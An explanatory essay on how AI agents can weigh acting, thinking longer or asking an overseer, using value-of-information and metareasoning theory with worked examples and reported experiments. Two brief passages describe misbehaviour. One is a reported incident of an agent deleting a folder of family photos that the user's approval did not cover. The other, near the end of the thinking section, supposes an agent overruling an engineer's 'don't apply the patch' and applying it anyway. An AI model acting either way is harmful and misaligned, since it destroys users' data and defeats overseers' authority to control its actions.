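# When an AI agent should act, think longer or ask a human

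## The three choices and what is needed to compare them

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task for a person over many steps. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. At nearly every step it can act on what it believes, spend more effort thinking or searching, or ask the person it works for (the overseer). Choosing among these options is a problem in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Statisticians, economists and engineers had worked out most of the basic theory by the late 1960s, with human decision-makers in mind. Researchers have since applied it to software that deletes files, books flights and sends email.

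Suppose an overseer tells an agent to clear old files off a shared drive. Most of the files are clearly no longer needed, but the agent cannot tell whether anyone still needs one particular folder. It can delete the folder, check the access logs to see who has opened it lately, or ask the overseer. Leaving the folder alone also counts as an action, and is often a reasonable one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, illustrates misunderstanding with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It suggests clarifying questions as one remedy. In February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov alleged that Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork had made a similar mistake, deleting a folder with roughly 15 years of family photos while tidying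 his wife's desktop. Apple's support staff later helped him recover the photos.

### Clarification, approval and handing over

"Asking" can mean three things. In clarification, the agent asks for a missing fact or preference ("does anyone still use this folder?") and then decides for itself. In approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for a yes or no. In handing over, the human decides instead of the agent. "Deferral" covers both approval and handing over.

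One product can ask for human help in more than one way. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in early 2025, was meant to seek approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. It asked the user to take over when a page required a password or payment details. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* lists the two as separate safeguards. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes similar distinctions between the roles a user can have. A "consultant" gives feedback and preferences but may have no way to take control, an "approver" signs off, and a "collaborator" can take over the work at any time. The essay argues that developers choose among these roles, and that even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before every action.

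The Davidov case shows why the distinction matters. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology outlet, reported that the agent had asked to delete temporary Office files and Davidov agreed. By his account, the photos disappeared when the agent tried to rename a folder and accidentally deleted it, which his approval did not cover. A clarifying question would presumably not have helped either, because the agent had no doubt about what he wanted and made its mistake in carrying it out. Asking, in any form, only helps with uncertainty that the agent has noticed.

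### The terms of the comparison

Comparing acting, thinking and asking requires putting them on a single scale. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to do this for language-model agents.

The agent's *belief* assigns a probability to each possible situation, such as 0.9 that nobody needs the folder and 0.1 that somebody does. In each situation, an action has a utility, a number for how good its outcome is for the overseer. The action's *expected utility* is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the situations. An agent that has to act now should pick the action with the highest expected utility.

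The *value of information* is how much an answer or observation is expected to improve the decision, before subtracting its cost. It is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, averaged over the answers that might come, minus the expected utility of the best action now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

Here q is the question, the sum runs over its possible answers y, P(y) is the probability the agent gives to each answer, and each "max" picks out the best action a. The order of operations matters because in the first term the agent hears the answer before choosing an action, so it can choose differently for different answers, whereas in the second it has to choose one action for all of them.

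The agent must weigh this against the *cost of asking*, meaning the human time, interruption and delay that a question causes, measured in the same units as utility. Dong and colleagues set a fixed cost per question for the user's time and effort. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, base the cost on length instead. In their question-answering experiments, the user sets one budget for words to read and another for words to write. A message within budget has no cost, and beyond that the cost rises linearly, reaching 1 at double the budget. Neither scheme accounts for timing, and a short question at a bad moment can have a higher cost than a long one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) therefore counts interruption and latency as the cost of asking in the middle of a task.

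The last term is *calibration*, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of a hundred folders a 0.9 chance of being disposable, about ninety of them are. An overconfident agent is right less often than its probabilities imply. Because the formula uses those probabilities, the agent will undervalue some questions it should ask.

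### The deletion example

The agent believes with probability 0.9 that deleting the folder is right. A correct deletion gains 10, because it frees space and finishes the job. A mistaken deletion loses 100, and leaving the folder in place gives 0.

Deleting the folder now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. So an agent that must decide at once should leave the folder alone, even though it is 90% sure that nobody needs it. With these stakes, deletion breaks even when the probability that nobody needs the folder is 10/11, or about 0.91.

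Next, suppose the agent asks an overseer who reliably knows the answer, and that asking subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff. With probability 0.9, the overseer says nobody needs the folder, and the agent deletes it and gains 10. With probability 0.1, the overseer says somebody needs it, and the agent leaves it and gains 0. The average payoff is 9 before subtracting the 1 for asking. The best the agent could do without asking was 0, so the value of information is 9, and the option of asking is worth 8 after the subtraction.

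The agent can also check the logs first. This subtracts 0.5 from the plan's value, compared with 1 for asking, and has a 60% chance of showing whether anyone needs the folder. (Assume that this chance is the same whether or not anyone needs it, so that an inconclusive check leaves the agent's belief at 0.9.) If the check is inconclusive, the agent can still ask. It would do so 40% of the time, so the plan is worth 9 − 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 8.1.

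| Plan | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
| Leave the folder | | 0 |
| Check the logs, never ask | 0.6 × 9 − 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Ask straight away | 9 − 1 | 8 |
| Check the logs, ask only if they fail | 9 − 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 | 8.1 |

Checking first is slightly better. The check subtracts 0.5 from the agent's payoff and makes a question unnecessary 60% of the time, so checking first is better whenever a question would subtract more than about 0.83 (0.5 / 0.6). If the overseer is sitting at the next desk and a question subtracts 0.2, the agent should just ask. If the overseer is asleep and a question subtracts 5, asking straight away is worth 4 and checking first is worth 6.5. The same arithmetic applies when the agent only thinks harder, without consulting anything outside itself. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) treats the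 result of a computation as an internal piece of information with its own value.

Confidence alone does not determine which choice is best. Suppose the agent's belief is still 0.9, but a backup exists and a mistaken deletion loses only 5. Deleting now is then worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. A perfect answer would still bring the average to 9, so the question is worth 0.5. That is too little to justify asking, and the agent should delete the folder. A rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 95%" would make the agent ask about both folders.

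How the agent asks also makes no difference here. With only two actions available and an overseer who knows the facts, "does anyone need this?", "may I delete it?" and "you decide" all lead to the same outcomes, so they are equally useful if they take the same time and effort. The outcomes can differ when there are more options. If the agent could also move the folder to an archive, a bare "no" to deletion would leave it unsure what to do next, whereas an explanation of who uses the folder, and how often, might be enough for it to decide.

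### Pricing information

Valuing information in this way comes from decision analysis, where the usual reference is "Information Value Theory", a 1966 paper by the American engineer Ronald Howard. Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's own cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. With no further information, the best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Learning its own cost in advance would raise the company's expected profit to only about 0.29, while learning the rival's bid would raise it to about 0.56. Although the company is uncertain about both quantities, information about the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much because it has a much greater effect on what the company should do.

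How much uncertainty a question would remove is a poor guide to whether it is worth asking. In the deletion example, the agent may have no idea who created the folder, but asking has no value unless some answer would change what the agent does.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

If asking had taken no time, money or effort, it could not have lowered the agent's expected utility. This holds for any decision, and the British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything known about the race to one based only on the jockey's name, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that decisions made on more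 evidence have an expected utility at least as high. Torsell points to earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by L. J. Savage.

The proof starts with the action that looks best now, A. The agent could ask its question, ignore the reply and do A regardless. That plan has the same expected utility as doing A now, because A's expected utility after each answer, averaged over the answers, equals its present expected utility. If the agent instead takes whichever action is best after each answer, that action is always at least as good as A. So asking first is at least as good as not asking, and it is strictly better unless the same action is best whatever the answer. In the deletion example, A is leaving the folder, and the whole gain comes from the reply that lets the agent switch to deleting.

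Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to a government that can impose one tax regime on the entire United States or pick the best regime for each state. The second policy cannot raise less income overall, because it raises at least as much in every state.

The theorem holds in expectation, so a particular answer can still mislead the agent. Real agents also only partly meet its assumptions.

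The theorem applies only if getting the answer takes no money or time and loses no opportunities. Asking must also change nothing except what the agent knows. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restrict their version to such questions, so that the same actions remain available and each is worth as much as before. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that waits overnight for a reply and finds the disk full in the morning.

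The human's answer has to be truthful, or the agent has to judge properly how far to believe it. Ahmed and Salow show that listening to an unreliable racing tipster for free cannot hurt in expectation, provided the listener has some opinion of how reliable the tipster is and weighs the tip accordingly. How well this protects the agent depends on how accurate its opinion is. If it mistakes a careless overseer for a careful one, it will expect a gain from asking that it does not get.

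The agent has to update its belief correctly and then act on the new belief. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that an agent gains nothing from asking if its choice of action does not depend on the answer. They also work out how far the guarantee holds for language models, which draft a few actions and keep the best instead of considering every possible action. In the simplest case, suppose that outcomes span a range D and that each draft independently has at most a probability δ of missing the best action. With K drafts, the agent then falls short of the ideal by at most D × δ^K on average. An answer is sure to help, before subtracting the cost of asking, if the value of information is larger than that. In the deletion example, D is 110 and the answer is worth 9. If δ is 0.2, the average shortfall with one draft could be as much as 22, so the answer is not guaranteed to help. With two drafts,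 the limit drops to 4.4 and the guarantee holds.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that is itself uncertain. This is reassuring, since overseers often give uncertain answers such as "probably not". However, *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to reasoners with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 0.7 and 0.95", under the plausible decision theories for handling them.

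Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions and a glance places the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is "odd". The evidence likewise favours the wrong answer at every other position. Someone offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and returning a dollar if it wins, would buy neither before looking and would always buy the losing one after. Philosophers dispute whether a person can receive evidence without knowing exactly what that evidence is, and whether the case refutes the theorem depends on the answer. The worry seems remote for an agent reading a typed reply. Imprecise belief seems the more serious problem, because it is far from obvious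 that a language model has anything as definite as a probability of 0.9.

Four views of how an agent should choose have developed around this theory. The first is that the agent should estimate the value of each option, as above, and take the best. The second is that it should defer to the human because it is unsure what the human wants, an idea that researchers have studied with a small model of a machine and its off-switch. The third, which is more cautious, is that it should ask whenever an error could not be undone. The fourth, which is more empirical, is that it should learn from data when to hand a decision to a human. These views differ on whether the agent's confidence should be trusted, whether thinking can replace asking, and how valuable a human's answer is.

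## Deciding when more thinking is no longer worth its cost

An agent that is unsure what to do can trace a plan's consequences further, compare more plans or recheck a calculation. Each of these steps takes time or computing power, so at some point the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational metareasoning* is the theory of when to do so. Under this theory, the agent should estimate the value of each reasoning step, as it should for any other option.

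The theory grew out of work on the value of information. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson noted in 1968 that the same mathematics could be used to estimate the value of a computation. In the same year, I. J. Good proposed using it to decide which lines of play a chess program should examine. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve this problem optimally before they act. Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell with Eric Wefald, developed the idea within artificial intelligence in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They separated the *object-level* decision (which action to take in the world) from the *metalevel* decision (which computation to perform next, or whether to stop).

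### What a step of thinking is worth

The central quantity is the value of computation. In the version that De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) use in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, it is

VOC(c) = Σ P(b′ | c) · max EU(a | b′) − max EU(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b is the agent's current belief, c is the computation, and P(b′ | c) is the probability that the agent will hold belief b′ after performing c. This is the formula for the value of information, except that it has a computation in place of a question and subtracts the cost.

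The agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its belief and evaluates the possible computations again. When no computation has a positive value, it takes the action that looks best.

Russell and Wefald simplified the cost term. According to Liu's 1999 summary of "Rational Metareasoning", a chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*, they assumed that thinking lowers the worth of every action by the same amount, and that this amount depends only on how long the thinking takes.

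Suppose an agent is repairing a broken website. It can restore yesterday's version, which has a utility of 6 because it brings the site back but loses a day's changes. Or it can apply a patch, which has a utility of 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The agent gives the patch a 25% chance of working, so the patch's expected utility is 2.5. If the agent had to act now, it would restore yesterday's version.

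Instead, the agent could find out whether the patch works by reasoning through it line by line, which lowers its payoff by 0.5. The patch works with probability 0.25, in which case the agent applies it and gets 10. Otherwise it restores the old version and gets 6. Before that reduction, the average is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, which is 1 more than the agent can get by acting now. The value of the computation is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent should think before acting.

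Now suppose the agent could work out more exactly what restoring yesterday's version would lose. This would reduce the payoff by 0.1 and show that restoring is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability. Restoring beats the patch's 2.5 in both cases, so the average payoff before subtracting the 0.1 stays at 6, and the computation is worth −0.1. Like asking a question, thinking has positive value only if some result would make the agent choose differently. If restoring were worth 10, even the line-by-line check would be wasted, because the patch could be worth at most 10.

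Horvitz and Breese's *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990) considers reasoning that improves an answer gradually. In its example, a clinician under time pressure needs a computed result before choosing a therapy. The quality of the result rises quickly at first and then levels off, following 1 − e^(−kt), where t is the time spent in seconds and k is the speed of improvement. Each second of delay harms the patient by an amount c. The computer should stop when the quality gained from another second equals that harm, which happens at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, it should work for 9.16 seconds, for a net value (quality minus harm) of 0.23. Doubling c cuts the ideal time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. When c is as large as k or larger, the ideal time is zero.

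### Thinking as a series of decisions

The formula above assumes that the agent acts as soon as the computation ends. But the agent could do another computation instead, and the value of the first one depends on what the agent would do next. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) explains that Russell and Wefald's full definition allows for this. Under that definition, the value of a computation is the improvement the agent can expect if it performs the computation and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the steps involved.

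Hay and colleagues formulate this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. The state is the list of results of the agent's computations so far. In each state, the agent either performs another computation at a fixed cost c, or stops and receives the expected utility of the action that then looks best. The value of a way of choosing computations is therefore the expected utility of the final action minus c times the expected number of computations.

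Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. In the website case, perfect information is worth 1 and c is 0.25, so the best policy performs at most four computations on average.

That limit applies only to the average, and an ideal agent can sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision was worth. Hay and colleagues give an example with two options. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes. A simulated success followed by a simulated failure returns the agent to its original beliefs, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again, regardless of what the agent has already spent. This could in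 principle repeat any number of times, though the probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length.

In other problems, there is a fixed limit on how many steps the best policy takes. If one option has a known success rate and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the limit is 1/(4c) − 3 steps, where c is the cost per step. At a cost of 0.01 per step, the limit is 22 steps.

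Finding the best policy for when to think and when to act is usually harder than solving the original problem. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) studies an agent that must decide at every moment whether to improve its plan or carry out the next step. Each state in this larger problem combines a state of the world with an internal state of the planning program. The direct way to list those internal states is to run the program to the end, but by then the agent has solved the original problem and no longer needs to decide whether solving it is worthwhile. The agent would also need to know in advance how the program's search will unfold, which it generally doesn't.

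Lin and colleagues prove that the larger problem is at most polynomially harder than the original, a modest increase by the standards of complexity theory. But their agent has one planning program and chooses only between running it further and acting. The problem is harder when the agent has to choose among many possible computations. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) shows that dividing thinking time among several candidate actions is NP-hard even when evaluating each action is extremely simple. NP-hardness usually means that exact solutions become impractical as problems grow.

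### Looking one step ahead

Most practical systems therefore choose as if the next computation would be the last. They use the simple formula at the start of this section to compare acting now with thinking for one more step and then acting. If the extra step looks worthwhile, they take it and repeat the comparison.

With this approach, the agent can stop thinking too early. In the website case, suppose the patch has two halves, each sound with probability 0.5, and works only if both are sound. The agent can check one half at a time, and each check lowers its utility by 0.25. If the first half is sound, the patch's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 5, which is still less than the 6 from restoring the old version. No result of the first check would change the agent's choice, so under the one-step rule the check has a value of −0.25 and the agent restores the old version.

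Yet checking both halves is a good plan. The agent needs the second check only if the first half is sound, so the average cost is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The gain before costs is still 1, so the plan is worth 0.625, compared with 0.5 for the single line-by-line check. Splitting the work into smaller, less costly checks has improved the best plan, but an agent following the one-step rule would miss it.

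Hay and colleagues prove that an agent following the one-step rule may stop thinking too early, but never too late. Callaway and colleagues add that the rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. They give the example of an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado, where this condition fails. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit is so harmful that one reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people in place, while two or more might.

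The chance to think later can also affect which action is best now. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, imagine a person choosing between a room with two boxes of money and a room with five, then opening one box. If the boxes all look the same, the choice of room doesn't matter, but if the person can peek into the boxes after entering, the room with five is better. If each box holds 10 or nothing with equal probability, a blind pick is worth 5 in either room, so an agent that ignores its own future thinking would value the rooms equally. With peeking, the smaller room is worth 7.5 and the larger about 9.7.

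Lin and colleagues tried looking further ahead as a remedy, but they got poor results because each extra step required a guess about what the planner would find, and the errors in these guesses accumulated.

Their one-step method did well in most of their tests. The agent had to cross a 100-by-100 grid in shifting winds, and both moving and planning added to its total cost. In the simplest version, in the tests that studied the cost of planning, the agent's starting plan had an average cost of about 1,089, compared with about 104 for the best possible plan. The one-step method beat every fixed schedule of planning, including those the researchers had tuned for the setting. It did much worse in a version where the wind kept blowing the agent away from its goal while it thought. There, planning for one to three rounds at the start and then only moving was close to the best policy. Russell and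 Wefald's assumption about time doesn't fit a case like this, because good actions can stop being good while the agent thinks.

Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) had already called the one-step assumption untenable in general. But their Othello program, which relied on one-step estimates, soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them. The rule seems a reasonable default when thinking brings steadily diminishing returns, but it is a poor one when several checks have to succeed before the agent would change its mind, as with many risky actions.

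### The regress objection

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. If an agent should estimate the value of each step of thinking before taking it, then perhaps it should first estimate whether that estimate is worth making, and so on without end.

Thorstad (2022) sets out the problem in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At first the options are amounts of money. But the person can also choose how to work out the amount, and then how to select a method for doing that. Each step adds options and makes the problem larger. The justification for enlarging the problem is the same each time, so it is unclear which of these problems the person really faces, or whether any of them has a rational solution.

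For someone building an agent, the regress is mostly a problem of overhead, which stays small if the rule for when to stop thinking takes little computation. Lin and colleagues designed their rule so that the work at each step grows only in proportion to the number of actions available. Horvitz and Breese also include the overhead in the calculation. They divide total time into executing a solution, metareasoning about how best to execute it, and deciding how to split time between those two. In their models, a formula determines the split, so deciding it takes a small, constant amount of time and no further level of reasoning is needed.

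Under the formula, an agent should sometimes spend a good deal of time on metareasoning. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1 and the agent's answer falls short of that by 1/(K × t), where t is the seconds of execution and K is the efficiency of the method. K starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each second the agent spends choosing a better method. If each second of delay lowers the answer's value by 0.001, the agent should spend nine seconds choosing the method and ten executing it, for a net value of 0.971. Going straight to execution would yield at most 0.937. If each second of delay lowers the value by 1, the agent should spend no time choosing a method.

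Another reply is to do the heavy computation in advance. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) proposed analysing records of past problem-solving offline and using the results to guide real-time decisions. Callaway and colleagues let a program learn when to stop thinking. Before subtracting a penalty for thinking longer, a computation's value lies somewhere between what it would be worth if the program acted straight afterwards and what perfect information would be worth. Their method learns by trial and error how to weight these two limits and the penalty.

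The researchers tested the learned policy on a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a share price will rise. The agent earned 1 point for a correct prediction and lost 1 for a wrong one. It could first gather up to 29 noisy pieces of evidence, each for a deduction from its score. Wherever more than one piece was worth gathering, the learned policy outperformed the one-step rule by 20% on average, and it never fell more than about 5% short of the optimum. In a second task, choosing among two to five options, it scored 0.654 out of a possible 0.660, compared with 0.60 for the one-step rule and 0.20 for always thinking as long as allowed. Both were toy problems, small enough for the researchers to calculate the optimum exactly.

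Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that designers should look for the program that performs best overall on the machine it has to run on. Designers control programs, and no real program can do the ideal amount of thinking before each decision. The best program for a given machine is called *bounded optimal*. It need not evaluate its own reasoning at all if a fixed rule performs better.

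This doesn't fully eliminate the regress, since the designer still has to decide how long to search for a good program. But the designer does that search only once, and the agent may use the result in millions of decisions.

Thorstad is less satisfied with a reply he credits to Jon Elster, that at some level the agent should simply stop deliberating and accept what is good enough. Thorstad agrees that some decisions should involve no higher-level deliberation, but says this is what a solution has to argue for. He also rejects the common view that an action is rational whenever a rational procedure produced it. He would judge the action and the procedure separately, each by its own expected utility. On this view, if an agent deletes the wrong folder after a quick check, the deletion can be a mistake even if stopping after a quick check was the right policy.

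### Teaching language models when to stop

The subject has practical use again because many language models reason by writing. A *chain of thought* is the text a model produces before its answer, and every token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and money. De Sabbata and colleagues observe that the usual training methods either lengthen or shorten this text on all questions, regardless of difficulty, or require the user to set a budget in advance.

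Their 2024 method puts the value of computation into the training reward. A chain of thought z, written for a question x with correct answer y, earns

R = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ · length(z)

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The last term subtracts a penalty of γ per token, which the researchers set at 0.1.

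In each round of training, the model writes four chains for every question. The researchers score them, discard those that score below the average for that question, and train the model on the rest. They ran five rounds, on up to 4,096 problems in school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the method with ordinary prompting with worked examples and with STaR, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own successful chains but ignores their length. The results, averaged over the test sets, were as follows.

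| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

The new reward cut the text by 35–42% compared with worked examples and by 23–32% compared with STaR. The saving in tokens is clear, but the small lead over STaR in accuracy could be chance, since the margins of error overlap. The models also learned to match chain length to difficulty. On the smaller model, chains for easy questions were up to 50% shorter than chains for hard ones.

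The method differs from the theory in three ways. Training compares chains with one another but never with the option of not thinking, so it can favor a chain whose benefit doesn't justify the extra thinking if the other three are worse. The reward also ignores stakes, so a wrong answer to a quiz question counts the same as a wrong answer about whether to delete a folder. Finally, computing the reward requires the correct answer, which is available only in training, so the finished model follows a learned habit instead of calculating the reward, much like the stopping policies of Callaway and colleagues.

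These were small models, and researchers have since turned to models trained to reason at length by default. *AdaptThink* (2025), by Jiajie Zhang and colleagues, trains a model to choose when to think. *CODA* (2026) allocates more computation to harder problems. But difficulty is only a rough measure of the value of computation, because a problem that the model will never solve is very difficult, yet thinking about it longer is worth nothing.

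*ESTAR* (2026) instead stops reasoning part-way through. This is closer to the original theory, in which the agent reassesses after every step. Stopping part-way requires some sign of whether more reasoning would help. *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024) reports that language models can predict part-way through an answer whether they could do better. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) examines whether reasoning models already have such a signal without special training.

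A bad start is a harder problem for these methods. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite evidence that models which begin with a poor approach seldom recover and lose nearly 20% in performance. They propose that a model should assess the task and choose a strategy before it writes anything, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the most valuable computation often comes before the first line of reasoning. There is also evidence that longer reasoning can make answers worse, whereas the answers of the theory's ideal reasoner cannot get worse on average with more thinking.

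### Asking as one more computation

When an agent uses tools, thinking longer can include gathering information. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (October 2026) weighs benefits against drawbacks in the same way for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It counts reasoning, using tools, collecting evidence and verifying results as sources of delay, and notes that some of these involve acting on the outside world.

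A question to the overseer can go on the same list. The mathematics allows evidence to come from outside the agent. In the classical statistical problem that Hay and colleagues start from, the evidence can be physical samples from batches of a product. In the website case, an engineer who knows whether the patch works can tell the agent exactly what it would learn by checking both halves. Checking costs 0.375 on average, so the agent should ask if a question costs less than that and check for itself if a question costs more. The choice between the access logs and the overseer in the deletion example works the same way.

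But the answer comes from a person, who also makes mistakes. In Hay and colleagues' model, the agent knows how strongly each simulation bears on the decision, and it can run more simulations to average out the noise. A person who misremembers what the patch does will probably give the same wrong answer when asked again.

Asking a human also differs from thinking because it interrupts somebody. How disruptive this is depends on what the person was doing, and the agent can't undo it, whereas it can stop its own thinking at any moment. Callaway and colleagues give every computation the same penalty and assume that it has no effect on the outside world. The disruption falls on the person rather than the agent, so the agent will ignore it unless the designer accounts for it. Under a reward that penalizes only tokens, as De Sabbata and colleagues' does, a twenty-word question would incur a far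 smaller penalty than a page of reasoning.

Unlike a computation, the overseer also has authority over the agent. The formula assumes that the agent is free to take whichever action looks best once it has learned the result. But if the engineer replies "don't apply the patch", that is an instruction as well as evidence about the patch. An agent that treated it only as evidence might check the code again, conclude that the engineer was probably mistaken, and apply the patch anyway.

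## Deciding when a question to a human is worth its cost

If a question to the overseer is another way to get information, the agent should ask it exactly when its value of information exceeds the cost of asking. The main difficulty is getting the belief, the utilities and the cost right.

### From probabilities to thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

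If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for doing nothing and asking have the same form as the one for acting, so plotting the three options against p gives three straight lines. Acting is best if the user wants the service and worst if they don't. Doing nothing is the reverse, and asking typically falls between the two in both cases. So the program should do nothing when p is low, act when p is high, and ask in between. The two thresholds are where the line for asking crosses the other two.

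The deletion example shows how the thresholds depend on the utilities. Let a correct deletion gain G, let a mistaken one lose L, and let c be the cost of asking an overseer who knows the answer. Leaving the folder is worth 0, asking is worth pG − c, and deleting without asking is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Asking therefore beats leaving the folder when p is above c/G, and beats deleting it when p is below 1 − c/L. With G at 10, this gives:

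| Loss from a mistake | Cost of asking | Leave the folder if p is below | Delete without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the agent should never ask, whatever the value of p, because mistakes do little harm and questions are a large burden. It should leave the folder alone if p is below a third and delete it if p is higher.

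Horvitz also describes how the thresholds change with circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is worse when the user is absorbed in another task, so the program should be surer before opening one. The window is less of a problem on a large screen, where it covers less of the user's work. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold for acting falls.

LookOut also adjusted the timing of its offers to help. Horvitz found that people spent more time reading longer messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. If the user didn't answer its question, it apologised and disappeared after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help. When it couldn't identify the date of a meeting, it could open the calendar at the most likely week and leave the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends this kind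 of partial help to avoid mistakes that the user would have to undo.

LookOut chose among three options for one possible goal, so two utilities were enough to describe the value of asking. An agent that can ask many questions must work out the value of each from the answers it might get. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) applies this value-of-information calculation to spoken dialogue, and notes that an exact calculation must consider every possible sequence of observations. Practical systems usually look only one question ahead.

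### Estimating the value of a question with a language model

Dong and colleagues use a language model to supply most of the quantities in the calculation. Their method works as follows:

1. The model states a probability for each thing that might be true, such as each illness the patient might have.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply in each of those cases. Weighting the predictions by the belief gives the probability of each reply.
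4. For each possible reply, the program adds the question and the imagined reply to the conversation and has the model state its probabilities again.
5. From these beliefs, the program calculates the question's value of information and subtracts its cost.
6. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, receives a real answer and starts again. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

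Suppose a patient has illness A with probability 0.6 or illness B with probability 0.4, and a correct diagnosis is worth 10. Guessing A now has an expected value of 6. The agent could instead ask a question that 90% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B would answer "yes", then diagnose A after a "yes" and B after a "no". It would be right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86, so the question is worth 8.6 − 6 = 2.6. If a correct diagnosis were worth only 1, the question would be worth 0.26. If asking costs 0.3, the agent should ask in the first case and guess A in the second.

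The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In a game of 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In medical diagnosis, it had to identify one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient conversations, for a reward of 10. In flight booking, it saw five of a user's past choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In online shopping, the researchers removed details from the user's request, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt".

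They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the rivals by trying nine settings at each cost. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the animal and medical tasks combined, the scores after subtracting the cost of questions were:

| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | Rival's score | Value-of-information method |
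|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions every time | 3.65 | 5.01 |
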